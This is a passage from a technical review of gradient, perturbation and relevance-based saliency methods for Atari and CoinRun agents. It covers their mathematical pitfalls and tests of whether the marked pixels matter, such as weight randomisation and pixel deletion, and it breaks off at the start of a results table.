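where zₐ is the logit of class a and the sum runs over all classes. Adding c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, while the logits' gradients can change arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an individual logit's gradient is meaningless on its own.

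Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG-19. They added up the activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then made Grad-CAM maps of a photograph containing a football. In maps made from the altered network's logits, the bright area moved to the top left corner, although the network's probabilities had not changed. Maps made from the probabilities still marked the ball. Further training would not correct the alteration, because the added term does not affect the training error.

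This was deliberate tampering, and ordinary logit maps do often mark the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit is also a rough measure of how typical the image is of its class. Gradient maps became more structured when they trained classifiers to improve that measure, and less structured when they trained them to worsen it. If they are right, a clear logit map may show what a typical dog looks like to the network rather than what separates dogs from cats.

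The argument applies differently to DQNs and actors. A DQN's action values estimate future reward, so adding an arbitrary c would make them wrong, and training would tend to correct the error. The shared part of a Q-map is therefore meaningful, but it mostly reflects how much future reward the agent expects. An actor's logits have no correct overall level, because only the differences between them affect the policy.

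Training an actor may leave part of the shared term random. Whenever training raises the chosen action's logit, it lowers the others by the same total amount. With plain gradient descent, the average of the last layer's weights across actions therefore stays at its random starting value. Every logit's gradient contains this average, passed back through the trained layers below. Optimisers that scale each weight's update separately, such as the one Greydanus and colleagues used, do not preserve this balance exactly. The argument follows from the algebra of the softmax, and the size of the effect in real agents is unknown.

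### Logits, probabilities and their logarithms

Differentiating the logarithm of the action's probability removes the shared term. Since log πₐ = zₐ − log Σ_b exp(z_b), the derivative is

∂log πₐ/∂xᵢ = ∂zₐ/∂xᵢ − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂xᵢ.

The second part is the average of the logits' derivatives, weighted by the policy. If every logit contains c, the derivative of c appears once in the first part and once in the average, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two cancel. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced a saliency method called DeepLIFT, uses a similar correction for classifiers, subtracting the unweighted average across classes from each class's weights.

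The gradient of the probability itself also omits the shared term, since

∂πₐ/∂xᵢ = πₐ ∂log πₐ/∂xᵢ.

But both gradients shrink when the agent is nearly certain. With two actions, the derivative of log πₐ is (1 − πₐ) times the derivative of the difference between the logits, and the derivative of πₐ is πₐ(1 − πₐ) times it. If a pixel changes the logit difference at a rate of 1, the derivatives are:

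| Probability of the action | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |

This shrinkage is a form of saturation. It may be why Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply their A3C actor's gradients by 250 to make them visible. With two actions, a probability of 99.6% for one of them would shrink the gradient by a factor of about 250. This is a guess, because the actor's gradients could be small for other reasons. The critic's output is in units of expected reward, so its gradients are not directly comparable with the actor's.

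Within one frame, the shrinkage affects every pixel equally. The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor πₐ, so their maps are identical when each is scaled to its own maximum. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found barely any difference between the two in a Grad-CAM example, where the same factor cancels. The choice matters more in a video with a fixed scale, because the map fades whenever the agent becomes confident.

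Researchers disagree about which output to use. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a later paper on DeepLIFT, suggests using logits because saturated probabilities can give misleading scores, and it subtracts the average to correct for the shared term. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but accept that logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients. For an agent choosing between two likely actions, the difference between their logits seems the best option because it has no shared term and does not shrink as the agent becomes more confident.

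Greydanus and colleagues used logits for their perturbation maps because probabilities gave less sharp results. Their score for a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. If blurring a patch raises each of Breakout's four logits by 1, the policy stays the same but the score is ½ × 4 = 2. Some of the extra sharpness could therefore come from logit changes that don't affect the agent's choice, so the problem can arise with perturbation maps as well as gradients.

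### Separate maps in Enduro and Seaquest

Wang and colleagues could map the state-value and advantage branches of their dueling network directly. In Enduro, the state-value map was bright on the score and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was bright mainly when a car was immediately ahead. This difference makes sense because steering matters little on an empty road, while a distant car can affect future reward before the agent has to avoid it. However, the published comparison covers only two moments in the game.

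The advantage map is also harder to interpret than it seems. If an agent always takes the best action, that action's true advantage is zero in every state, so its gradient is zero too. The dueling network avoids this by subtracting the average advantage, so the result is the difference between the action's value and the average value across actions. Wang and colleagues' formula for the map appears to use the advantage branch's output before this subtraction. If so, the map may include a term shared by all actions that has no effect on the action values.

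In Rosynski and colleagues' noisy Seaquest maps, the plain gradients of the dueling agent's advantage branch were somewhat stronger on the submarine, and the state-value branch's were somewhat stronger on the oxygen bar. This agent never learned to surface for air, so its state value could be sensitive to the oxygen bar without the agent having learned how to respond to it.

The difference was easier to see with guided backpropagation. In the best-trained Seaquest agent, the fish and the collected divers stood out more in the state-value map. In one frame, the agent had all six divers, which earn extra reward when it surfaces. In Breakout, the advantage map was slightly stronger on the paddle, while the state-value map was stronger where the ball could break through the bricks.

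Mapping the branches separately also exposed programming errors. While developing the attention agent, Rosynski and colleagues had a version that scored 3,000 to 3,500 points on Seaquest, about as many as a comparable network, so the score gave no sign of a fault. Guided backpropagation showed that only the advantage branch had learned, while the gradients of the state-value branch were "very strong but chaotic". They traced this to a wrongly connected layer and an error in merging the branches.

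In Wang and colleagues' design, the advantage branch alone is enough to choose an action, which helps explain how the faulty agent could still play well. The case is good evidence that separate maps can help with debugging, because the researchers found mistakes in the program. It is weaker evidence that plain gradients can help, because their maps look chaotic even when the network works.

Actors and critics can differ in the same way. In Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation maps for Space Invaders, the actor responded to an alien as the agent began to aim at it. The critic responded once the agent had fired and a reward was near, so a map of the critic alone would have missed the start of the aiming.

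### Stacked frames

A DQN's derivatives can cancel when added across its four frames, and one reason is the network's sensitivity to movement. The simplest detector of movement, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, has a derivative of +1 with respect to the newer frame and −1 with respect to the older one.

A slightly better detector responds when a ball moves from position p to position q:

h = ReLU(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ + qₜ − qₜ₋₁).

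If the ball has brightness 1 on a black background, h is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. The ReLU is on, and the derivatives are:

| Position | Older frame | Newer frame | Sum with sign | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, where the ball was | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| q, where the ball is | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

The signed sum measures the effect of brightening a position in both frames together, rather than in just one. A motionless spot would have the same effect on the input, and a movement detector should not respond to it, so the map is blank. A map of only the newer frame marks p as strongly as q, although the ball has left p. Some of the bright patches beside moving objects in agents' maps may likewise mark positions the objects have left, rather than being noise.

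Rosynski and colleagues saw much the same pattern in the dueling agent for Breakout. In the map for each of the three older frames, gradients were positive at the ball's position in that frame and strongly negative around its current position. They used guided backpropagation, so plain gradients might look different, but the signs match those of the movement detector. Showing four signed maps side by side avoids the cancellation and keeps the information about movement.

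### Agents with memory

Many agents with a memory layer receive only one frame at a time. Their output depends on that frame and on the memory, which depends on all the earlier frames. A saliency map of the current frame holds the memory fixed, so it doesn't show how anything the agent has already stored affects the output.

Differentiating only with respect to the current frame can omit most of the gradient. Suppose the memory keeps 90% of its previous value and adds a signal xₜ from the new frame, so that mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + xₜ, and the output is mₜ. The derivative is 1 for the current signal xₜ and 0.9ᵏ for the signal from k steps earlier. Over a long game these derivatives add up to nearly 10, so the current frame accounts for only about a tenth of the total.

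Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame of an agent with memory, so their perturbation maps have the same limitation. As the ball approached the agent's paddle in Pong, the map marked the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They attributed this to the ball's predictable path, which leaves the agent little need to watch it. But the agent needs some record of the path to predict it, and the blurring left that record intact, so the ball may have mattered a great deal a few frames earlier.

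They tested the memory separately by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball hit the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also cannot show which earlier pixels the memory came from. Backpropagating through the memory to earlier frames can show this, and Rosynski and colleagues used guided backpropagation to produce one such map for a frame nine steps in the past.

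Hilton and colleagues avoided the problem by training an agent without memory on single frames. They painted two small squares in the top left corner of each frame, whose shades showed the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. A map of one frame then covers everything the network receives, but the agent keeps no information about objects once they are out of view. In one failed level, the agent jumped too far to the right and hit a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had briefly hidden.

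## Methods that try to clean the map, and what each changes

Some methods for cleaning gradient maps average the gradient over many images. Others change the rule for passing derivatives back through the network, or measure the effect of larger changes to the frame instead of tiny ones. Frequency filtering, described earlier, alters only the finished map.

Most of these methods also factor the frame's contents into the score. This can make a black background dark in the map regardless of the gradients there, as multiplying the map by the frame does.

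### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. With n copies, the score of pixel i is

(1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is a fresh set of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues designed it for gradients that jump between nearby images. In one example they moved a photograph a short way towards a copy that looked identical to a person. The classifier was right all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly.

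Averaging nearly removes the jump in the first pixel's score in the two-pixel network from earlier. With the second pixel at 0.4, the plain gradient score jumped from 0 to 6 as the first pixel's brightness went from 0.349 to 0.351. With noise of σ = 0.1, the ReLU is on in about half of the noisy copies at both brightnesses, so SmoothGrad gives scores of 2.98 and 3.02.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixels, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies, which take 50 forward and backward passes. For Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and σ = 0.1.

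Averaging removes only the noise that differs between copies. A linear network with random weights has the same speckled map for every copy, so SmoothGrad would leave that map unchanged. Stride grids and any centre bias from the network's layout should remain too, because they are tied to fixed positions in the frame. If a pixel's derivative varies randomly around zero, averaging 50 signed values shrinks it about sevenfold, but taking absolute values before averaging leaves the pixel as bright as before.

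Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They write the average as a series, the plain gradient plus terms built from higher derivatives, and find no smoothing term in it. This seems to be a disagreement about wording, since averaging a function over Gaussian noise is normally called smoothing. The series also fits ReLU networks badly, because their higher derivatives are zero inside each linear region. In the two-pixel network with the first pixel at 0.6, noise with σ = 0.2 turns the ReLU off in about 13% of copies and lowers the score from 6 to 5.2, whereas the series would leave it at 6.

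The new assumption is that the network can still handle the noisy copies sensibly, which is doubtful for Atari. Suppose the ball covers four pixels in each of the four frames, at a brightness of 0.6. Deleting it moves the input a distance of 0.6 × √16 = 2.4. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to all 28,224 numbers moves the input about 0.1 × √28,224 = 16.8, seven times as far. The agent has never seen Breakout screens covered in faint static, so we may learn little about normal play from its gradients on them.

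Black pixels have a further problem, because half of the noise would make them darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add more noise to the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes keeping every noisy copy within the valid range. On a black background, though, clipping turns the noise into grey dots with an average brightness of 0.04. Shrinking each pixel's noise until it stays in range would leave a fully black pixel with no noise.

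These worries are based on arithmetic, and there is some evidence against them. Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on photographs and found that it helped most when the object had a uniform background. Beylier and colleagues found that in Breakout, SmoothGrad exaggerated the bricks compared with three other saliency methods, for two of their four learning algorithms. They suspect that brightness from the ball or the score display spread into the bricks and that averaging amplified it.

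Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the inputs during training made the maps clearer, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. An agent trained this way would already have seen noisy inputs, but it would be a different agent from the one the researcher set out to explain.

### Integrated gradients: choosing a starting image

Integrated gradients is designed to deal with saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′ that represents the absence of information. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real image x, average the gradient along the way, and multiply it by the total change in each pixel:

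IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a slope of zero at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the length of the path, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations, and recommend checking the total against this difference to see whether more are needed.

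"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, uses a black image as the baseline for object recognition. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, so in Breakout the entire empty background, which is black, would score zero.

A black baseline would also hide a gap in the bricks, which is black but matters a great deal. A researcher could instead use a baseline in which bricks fill the gap, so that only the gap's pixels differ from it and the whole change in output is divided among them. Neither baseline is wrong, but the black one shows what the lit pixels contribute compared with a blank screen, while the filled one shows what the gap contributes compared with an intact wall.

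Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline's output to be near zero. An agent may well give a blank screen a substantial state value, and the scores then explain only the difference between the current frame's value and that one. Another concern is that the path from the blank screen to the current frame passes through dimmed versions of the game that the agent has never seen.

A black baseline can help with movement. The movement detector described earlier had large derivatives at both of the ball's positions in both frames. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would give the ball a score of 1 in each frame and the two empty positions a score of 0. The resulting map shows a clean trail, but it no longer shows that brightening an empty position would have lowered the detector's output.

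Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in general no saliency map can both be complete and depend only on the linear piece of the network that contains the image. In their example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients scores the inputs 2.5 and 3.5 at the point (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses, although the output at both points is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated gradients is therefore a poor guide to how a small change to the current input would affect the output, which is the one thing the plain gradient gets right.

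Their alternative, FullGrad, also scores the constants that each layer adds. In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.4), multiplying each pixel by its derivative gives 6 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. The constants −0.3 and 1 contribute −0.9 and 1, so the total equals the network's output of 2.5. FullGrad turns the constants' contributions in each convolution layer into a map and adds these maps to the pixel map. This assumes that a constant's contribution belongs to the place where the layer applied it.

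Supporters of integrated gradients often cite proofs that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. These results help justify the straight path from baseline to input, but they don't determine which baseline suits Breakout.

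### Guided backpropagation: dropping negative signals

Guided backpropagation passes a derivative back through a ReLU only if the unit was on, as in ordinary backpropagation, and the derivative is also positive. This removes the mixture of positive and negative contributions that produces much of the speckle. Like the plain map, the method takes one forward and one backward pass.

The map from guided backpropagation is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. For example, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero. When x is positive, the derivatives of the two terms are 1 and −1, which cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives x a score of 1, although x has no effect on the output.

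Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation mostly reproduces the input. They analyse a randomly weighted network with one convolution layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. If the network has enough filters, the guided map is approximately the input image for any choice of output. The plain gradient map of the same network is random noise.

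A filter turns on at an image patch only if its weights partly match that patch. Adding up many random active filters cancels the mismatched parts and leaves the patch. In the plain gradient, about half of these filters are added and half subtracted, so the patch cancels too. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive half, so the patch remains.

Nie and colleagues estimate that recovering the input accurately takes at most about a thousand filters when each covers 3 by 3 colour pixels, and more when the filters are larger. The DQN's first layer has only 32 filters with 256 weights each, so it should redraw the frame rather poorly. The network that Greydanus and colleagues used also has 32, but with only 9 weights each, so it should do much better. This comparison assumes random weights. Trained filters are more alike, so some patches activate none of them, which may be why guided maps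 of trained networks leave out part of the background.

Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained classifier. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided maps for randomly chosen classes looked almost the same, while the plain maps differed greatly.

That is a serious problem for anyone using the method to explain a choice between actions. But image recovery can't fully explain guided maps in agents, because Rosynski and colleagues got different maps from the state-value and advantage branches and used them to find a programming error. Differences between guided maps may well be informative, but a crisp outline of the submarine in a single map is much weaker evidence, since the submarine is crisp in the frame.

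### Grad-CAM: stopping at the last convolution layer

Grad-CAM avoids the speckle and grids that build up on the way back through the convolutions by stopping at the last convolution layer. It first averages the derivative over all the positions in each channel, then uses these averages to weight the channels' activity:

wₖ = average over positions p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p),

score(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)),

where Aₖ(p) is the activity of channel k at position p. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

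In the DQN this gives a 7-by-7 map, which researchers enlarge to cover the frame. Each cell depends on a patch 36 pixels wide, so the smoothness comes from low resolution. The map can't separate the ball from a paddle a few pixels away.

Grad-CAM's averaging of derivatives over positions is suitable only if a channel affects the output in the same way everywhere. This holds for classifiers that average the last grid before a single output layer, because the derivative is then equal at every position. The DQN has separate weights for each position, so the derivative can vary. Suppose one channel detects the ball, and the output is the value of moving left minus the value of moving right. The derivative might be +1 across the left half of the frame and −1 across the right half. The average is about zero, so Grad-CAM would give the channel almost no weight and not highlight the ball, even though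 the ball's position decides the action.

### Relevance propagation: sharing out the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's value instead of a derivative and divides it among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the version that Beylier and colleagues used for Atari agents, unit j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺] Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the unit's activity, wⱼₖ is the weight joining it to unit k above, and ⁺ means that negative values count as zero. If three units contribute 2, 1 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 3, they receive 2, 1 and 0. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

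This rule addresses several causes of noise. It ignores the size of the local slope, so it still passes scores through a saturated unit that is active, and it has no positive and negative terms to cancel. It takes about as much computation as a plain gradient map. A researcher who uses it has to accept that contributions are the right thing to share out and that evidence against an output should get no score. Other versions of the rule keep negative contributions, and Beylier and colleagues used one of these for their simulated arm.

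Sundararajan and colleagues object that the rule depends on how the network is built, so two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different relevance maps, even though their gradients are the same.

The map's sharpness is also limited at the first layer, where Beylier and colleagues divided relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of pixel brightness. A black pixel beside the ball can therefore receive as much relevance as the ball if both lie under the same filter. With the DQN's filters, this could spread the ball's relevance over a patch several pixels wide.

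### Perturbation maps: a slope in one direction

To blur the frame I around position (i, j), Greydanus and colleagues compute

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a soft round mask centred on (i, j). The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the mask has one of 5. The score for the policy is half the squared change in the logits z:

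S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖².

For the critic, it is half the squared change in the state value. The 256 scores in each map take 256 extra forward passes.

Greydanus and colleagues read the perturbation score as a kind of gradient. If the blur changes the frame only slightly, the change in the logits is the slope in the direction of the blur times the size of the change to the frame, and the score is proportional to the square of the change in the logits. A plain gradient considers every pixel separately, while the perturbation score considers only one direction for each patch, the one that makes the objects there less distinct. They suggest that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret.

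Suppose brightening one pixel of the ball raises a logit at a rate of 4, and brightening its neighbour lowers the logit at the same rate. The gradient map marks both pixels strongly. If the blur darkens both by 0.5, the two effects cancel and the logit doesn't change.

For small objects, the score is only a rough approximation of a slope. A blur of this width reduces the peak of a one-pixel dot to about 2% of its original brightness, so it nearly deletes the ball. Many ReLUs may switch on or off during such a large change. This can help the method detect an effect even where the output is flat near the original frame, but the score is no longer the slope at that frame.

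The map also depends on the choice of blurring. Greydanus and colleagues rejected grey squares because a square adds colours and edges, and might even make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. In Breakout, a small grey square on the background might look like a ball. But blurring doesn't change a uniform area, so empty background far from any object scores exactly zero, as would the inside of a large block of one colour. Covering the same places with a grey square could give high scores for the same agent.

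### Moving from pixels to objects in CoinRun

"Understanding RL Vision", which describes a CoinRun agent that mistook a background shape for a coin, computes attribution at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. It uses the third of five convolution layers because that layer's channels responded to recognisable things such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Features closer to the pixels seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements, and features in later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher.

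They applied integrated gradients to the activity a of this layer, with zero activity as the baseline:

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where F is the part of the network from that layer to the state value. Ten steps were enough for their purposes. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and gave each group a colour, so that a viewer could see that a buzzsaw had lowered the state value, as well as where it was.

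They designed the network to suit the method. They made each pooling window the same size as its stride to avoid grid patterns in the gradient. They also pooled by averaging squared values instead of taking the maximum, so that the gradient would change more smoothly. Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to help most, because it concentrated the object detectors in one layer.

Editing the next layer's weights so that the network ignored one group of channels, the buzzsaw feature, raised failures caused by buzzsaws from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature. Making buzzsaws invisible raised those failures to 32.2%, so the agent also had another way of detecting them.

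The scores could still mislead. A buzzsaw sometimes had a positive score in one cell and a negative score in the next. The researchers' best guess was that the network splits credit arbitrarily between things that appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, the network could add 1% to the state value for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same result.

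The approach may not transfer to Atari. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels instead of 100,000, they could make sense of far fewer features. They suggest that interpretable features need varied training, but call the idea highly unproven. Breakout has the same layout every time, so an agent trained on it may have hidden features closer to those of the agents trained on few levels.

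### One Breakout frame through each method

In a hypothetical frame, the ball is dropping to the left of the paddle and the agent has nearly dug a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. If the chosen output depends on both the ball and the tunnel, then, judging from their formulas, the methods should give roughly the following maps. A real network could differ.

| Method | Ball | Black gap in the bricks | Empty background |
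|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Bright, with marks where it was in earlier frames | May be bright | Speckle, and marks where a ball could appear |
| SmoothGrad | Bright and smoother | May be bright | Less random speckle, but any grid remains |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Bright only on lit pixels | Always dark | Always dark |
| Guided backpropagation | Sharp outline | Bright brick edges around it | Mostly dark |
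| Grad-CAM | Broad blob, or nothing if the channel averages out | Blends with nearby bricks | Depends on nearby cells |
| Relevance propagation | Bright patch a few pixels wide | Brick edges may be bright | Mostly dark away from objects |
| Perturbation map | Soft round patch | Bright if smearing the bricks into it matters | Exactly dark away from objects |

Real perturbation maps of Breakout agree with the last row. In Greydanus and colleagues' agent, the actor's map marked the ball and paddle. The critic's map was fairly inactive before the agent started tunnelling. Twenty frames later it began to mark the far left of the brick wall, and it kept marking it for the next 70 frames.

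Of the methods in the table, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad could clearly show how sensitive the agent is to a ball appearing in an empty part of the screen. The cleaner maps omit this information, so they don't help someone find where a stray dot would confuse the agent.

### Recent work on agents

Saulières's survey appeared in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024, so there is no comparable count of newer methods. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues took a different approach, tracking totals for each object through training without trying to clean each map.

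To get these totals, the researchers first use relevance propagation to find the units in the 512-unit layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance. They make a map for each of these units, add up the relevance on each object, and weight each sum by the unit's relevance to the output. They average the results over the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network. For Atari games, they get the positions of moving objects from the console's memory. However, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an object, and every frame must show all of the objects without overlap.

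Adding up an object's scores doesn't remove noise if the map contains absolute values, as the gradient-based versions do. If speckle is equally bright everywhere, bricks that cover 1,000 pixels contain 250 times as much of it as a ball that covers four. Size also affects relevance propagation. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their version of Pong, the ball's share of the relevance was already much larger before training.

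They therefore rely on comparisons between agents and between stages of training, which partly cancel out such a constant bias. In Breakout, the four saliency methods they tried generally showed the same rises and falls in each object's share during training, but gave different sizes for the shares. The trends are therefore more believable than any single map, though methods that share a bias could still give the same wrong answer.

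## Tests of whether the marked pixels matter to the agent

Researchers need to check a saliency map against the network, as well as compare saliency methods with one another. They can alter the network or the frame and see what effect this has, or they can build an agent knowing in advance what its decisions depend on.

### Replacing the learned weights

An agent's weights hold everything it has learned. If its saliency map looks the same after random weights replace the learned ones, the map can't be showing anything the agent learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and tried it on image classifiers.

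"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, until the whole network was random, and compared the new map with the original at each step. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A related test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

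Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random, on any of the networks or datasets. They looked different for the network trained on shuffled labels, but still marked most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare the method to an edge detector, which can trace the outline of a bird in a photograph without using a neural network.

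With integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the maps' absolute values stayed in a similar order. But when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies by the image, so the image's shapes appear in the map whatever the weights are. This effect was particularly strong for digits on an empty background, and many Atari screens are also mostly empty. Someone who tests an agent's maps only by eye, or only with absolute values, could easily miss the effect.

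The test is easy to pass. A map of random numbers seeded with the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely with the weights, but it would be worthless. The speckle in plain gradient maps may help them pass in the same way, since noise that depends on the weights lowers the correlation. Even so, researchers sometimes treat a pass as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on an image classifier, concludes that the "salient regions highlighted by our model are indeed what the model sees".

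A correlation slightly above zero is also hard to interpret, because randomizing the weights leaves the network's layout unchanged. Under the path-count rule, the one-frame gradient maps of two DQNs with unrelated random weights should have a rank correlation of about 0.2 in absolute value, only because both are brighter in the middle. The correlation would be higher for maps that add up all four frames, since adding evens out some of the noise. A researcher could measure this baseline by comparing maps from several copies of the agent's network with different random weights.

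### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Rosynski and colleagues reject the claim that guided backpropagation acts like an edge detector, at least for game-playing agents. Their best evidence comes from a Seaquest agent that had learned to stay at one depth and shoot whatever appeared to its left or right. The guided backpropagation map had strong gradients on a fish at that depth and hardly any on two fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have outlined all three.

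This is a reasonable argument against the idea that guided maps only trace edges. But Rosynski and colleagues looked only at the maps of trained agents and did not run the weight-randomisation test they were disputing. An untrained network also has separate fully connected weights for each part of the screen, so it might mark one fish more strongly than another by chance. An observer who already knows how the agent plays will find marks on the right fish convincing whether they result from training or chance. A researcher could settle the matter by computing guided maps of the same frames with many sets of random weights and checking whether the fish at the favoured depth still stood out.

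Rosynski and colleagues also had a network whose guided maps were blank. They found that its upper layers were not learning, and the network began to work when they replaced those layers. An edge detector could not have helped them here, but the derivative was zero at the output, so a plain gradient map would have been blank too. The case therefore provides little evidence about guided maps of a network that works.

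Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a stronger reason to doubt the original verdict. They point out that a typical test image contains one object, which determines the label. A random network's map may highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the saliency method were sound.

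They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they took one small photograph from each of two groups of classes and put them together in random order. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. In their examples, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for random networks.

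So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, if the task is one that can reveal this. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients, and they worry that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Their evidence is mainly example maps, though, and it seems to conflict with the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found, where plain gradient maps also highlighted an irrelevant block. The two studies used different datasets and networks, so both results may be right.

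The choice of task also matters for games. In Breakout, the ball, the paddle and the bricks all affect play, so a guided map that outlines everything on the screen could be correct. Seaquest is a better test because an agent may ignore some of the fish. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still repeats the original verdict.

### Random weights in Atari agents

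Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQNs for Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, using 1,000 states from each game. They tested five perturbation methods, and the maps generally changed as they should. The main exception was the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents. Its maps changed little when the test randomised only the output layer.

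The blurring score suggests why, because it adds up the squared changes in all the outputs and halves the sum. Suppose blurring a patch changes the last hidden layer by a vector Δh, and the output layer has n outputs and random weights with mean zero and variance c. The expected score is then

½ n c ‖Δh‖².

A random output layer therefore tends to rank patches by how much they disturb the hidden layer, regardless of how the disturbance affects the agent's choice of action. If the trained output layer gives much the same ranking, randomising it will hardly change the map.

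Huber and colleagues found that covering patches with black instead of blurring them made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action's value made the maps depend much more on the output layer. A plain gradient map starts from one chosen output, so it should also depend on that layer. None of the teams mentioned so far checked this by randomising an agent's weights and comparing its plain gradient maps before and after.

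### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

In a master's thesis, Helmboldt ran a deletion test on two Breakout agents that used double DQN, a variant of DQN. The weaker agent scored 38 points and the stronger one 380. They had the same network and training settings, except that the stronger agent received an end-of-game signal whenever it lost a life.

At each step, Helmboldt computed a saliency map from the intact frames, set the highest-ranked pixels to black, and let the agent choose its action from the altered frames. The agent played one full game for each method and each amount of deletion, up to 10% of the pixels. Helmboldt recorded how much deletion reduced the score to 5% of normal, which is about the level of random play for the stronger agent.

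RISE covers the frame with thousands of random masks and records which ones lower the output. LIME divides the frame into segments, deletes random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results. For LIME, Helmboldt divided the frame using two algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb.

| Method | Deletion needed, agent scoring 38 | Deletion needed, agent scoring 380 |
|---|---|---|
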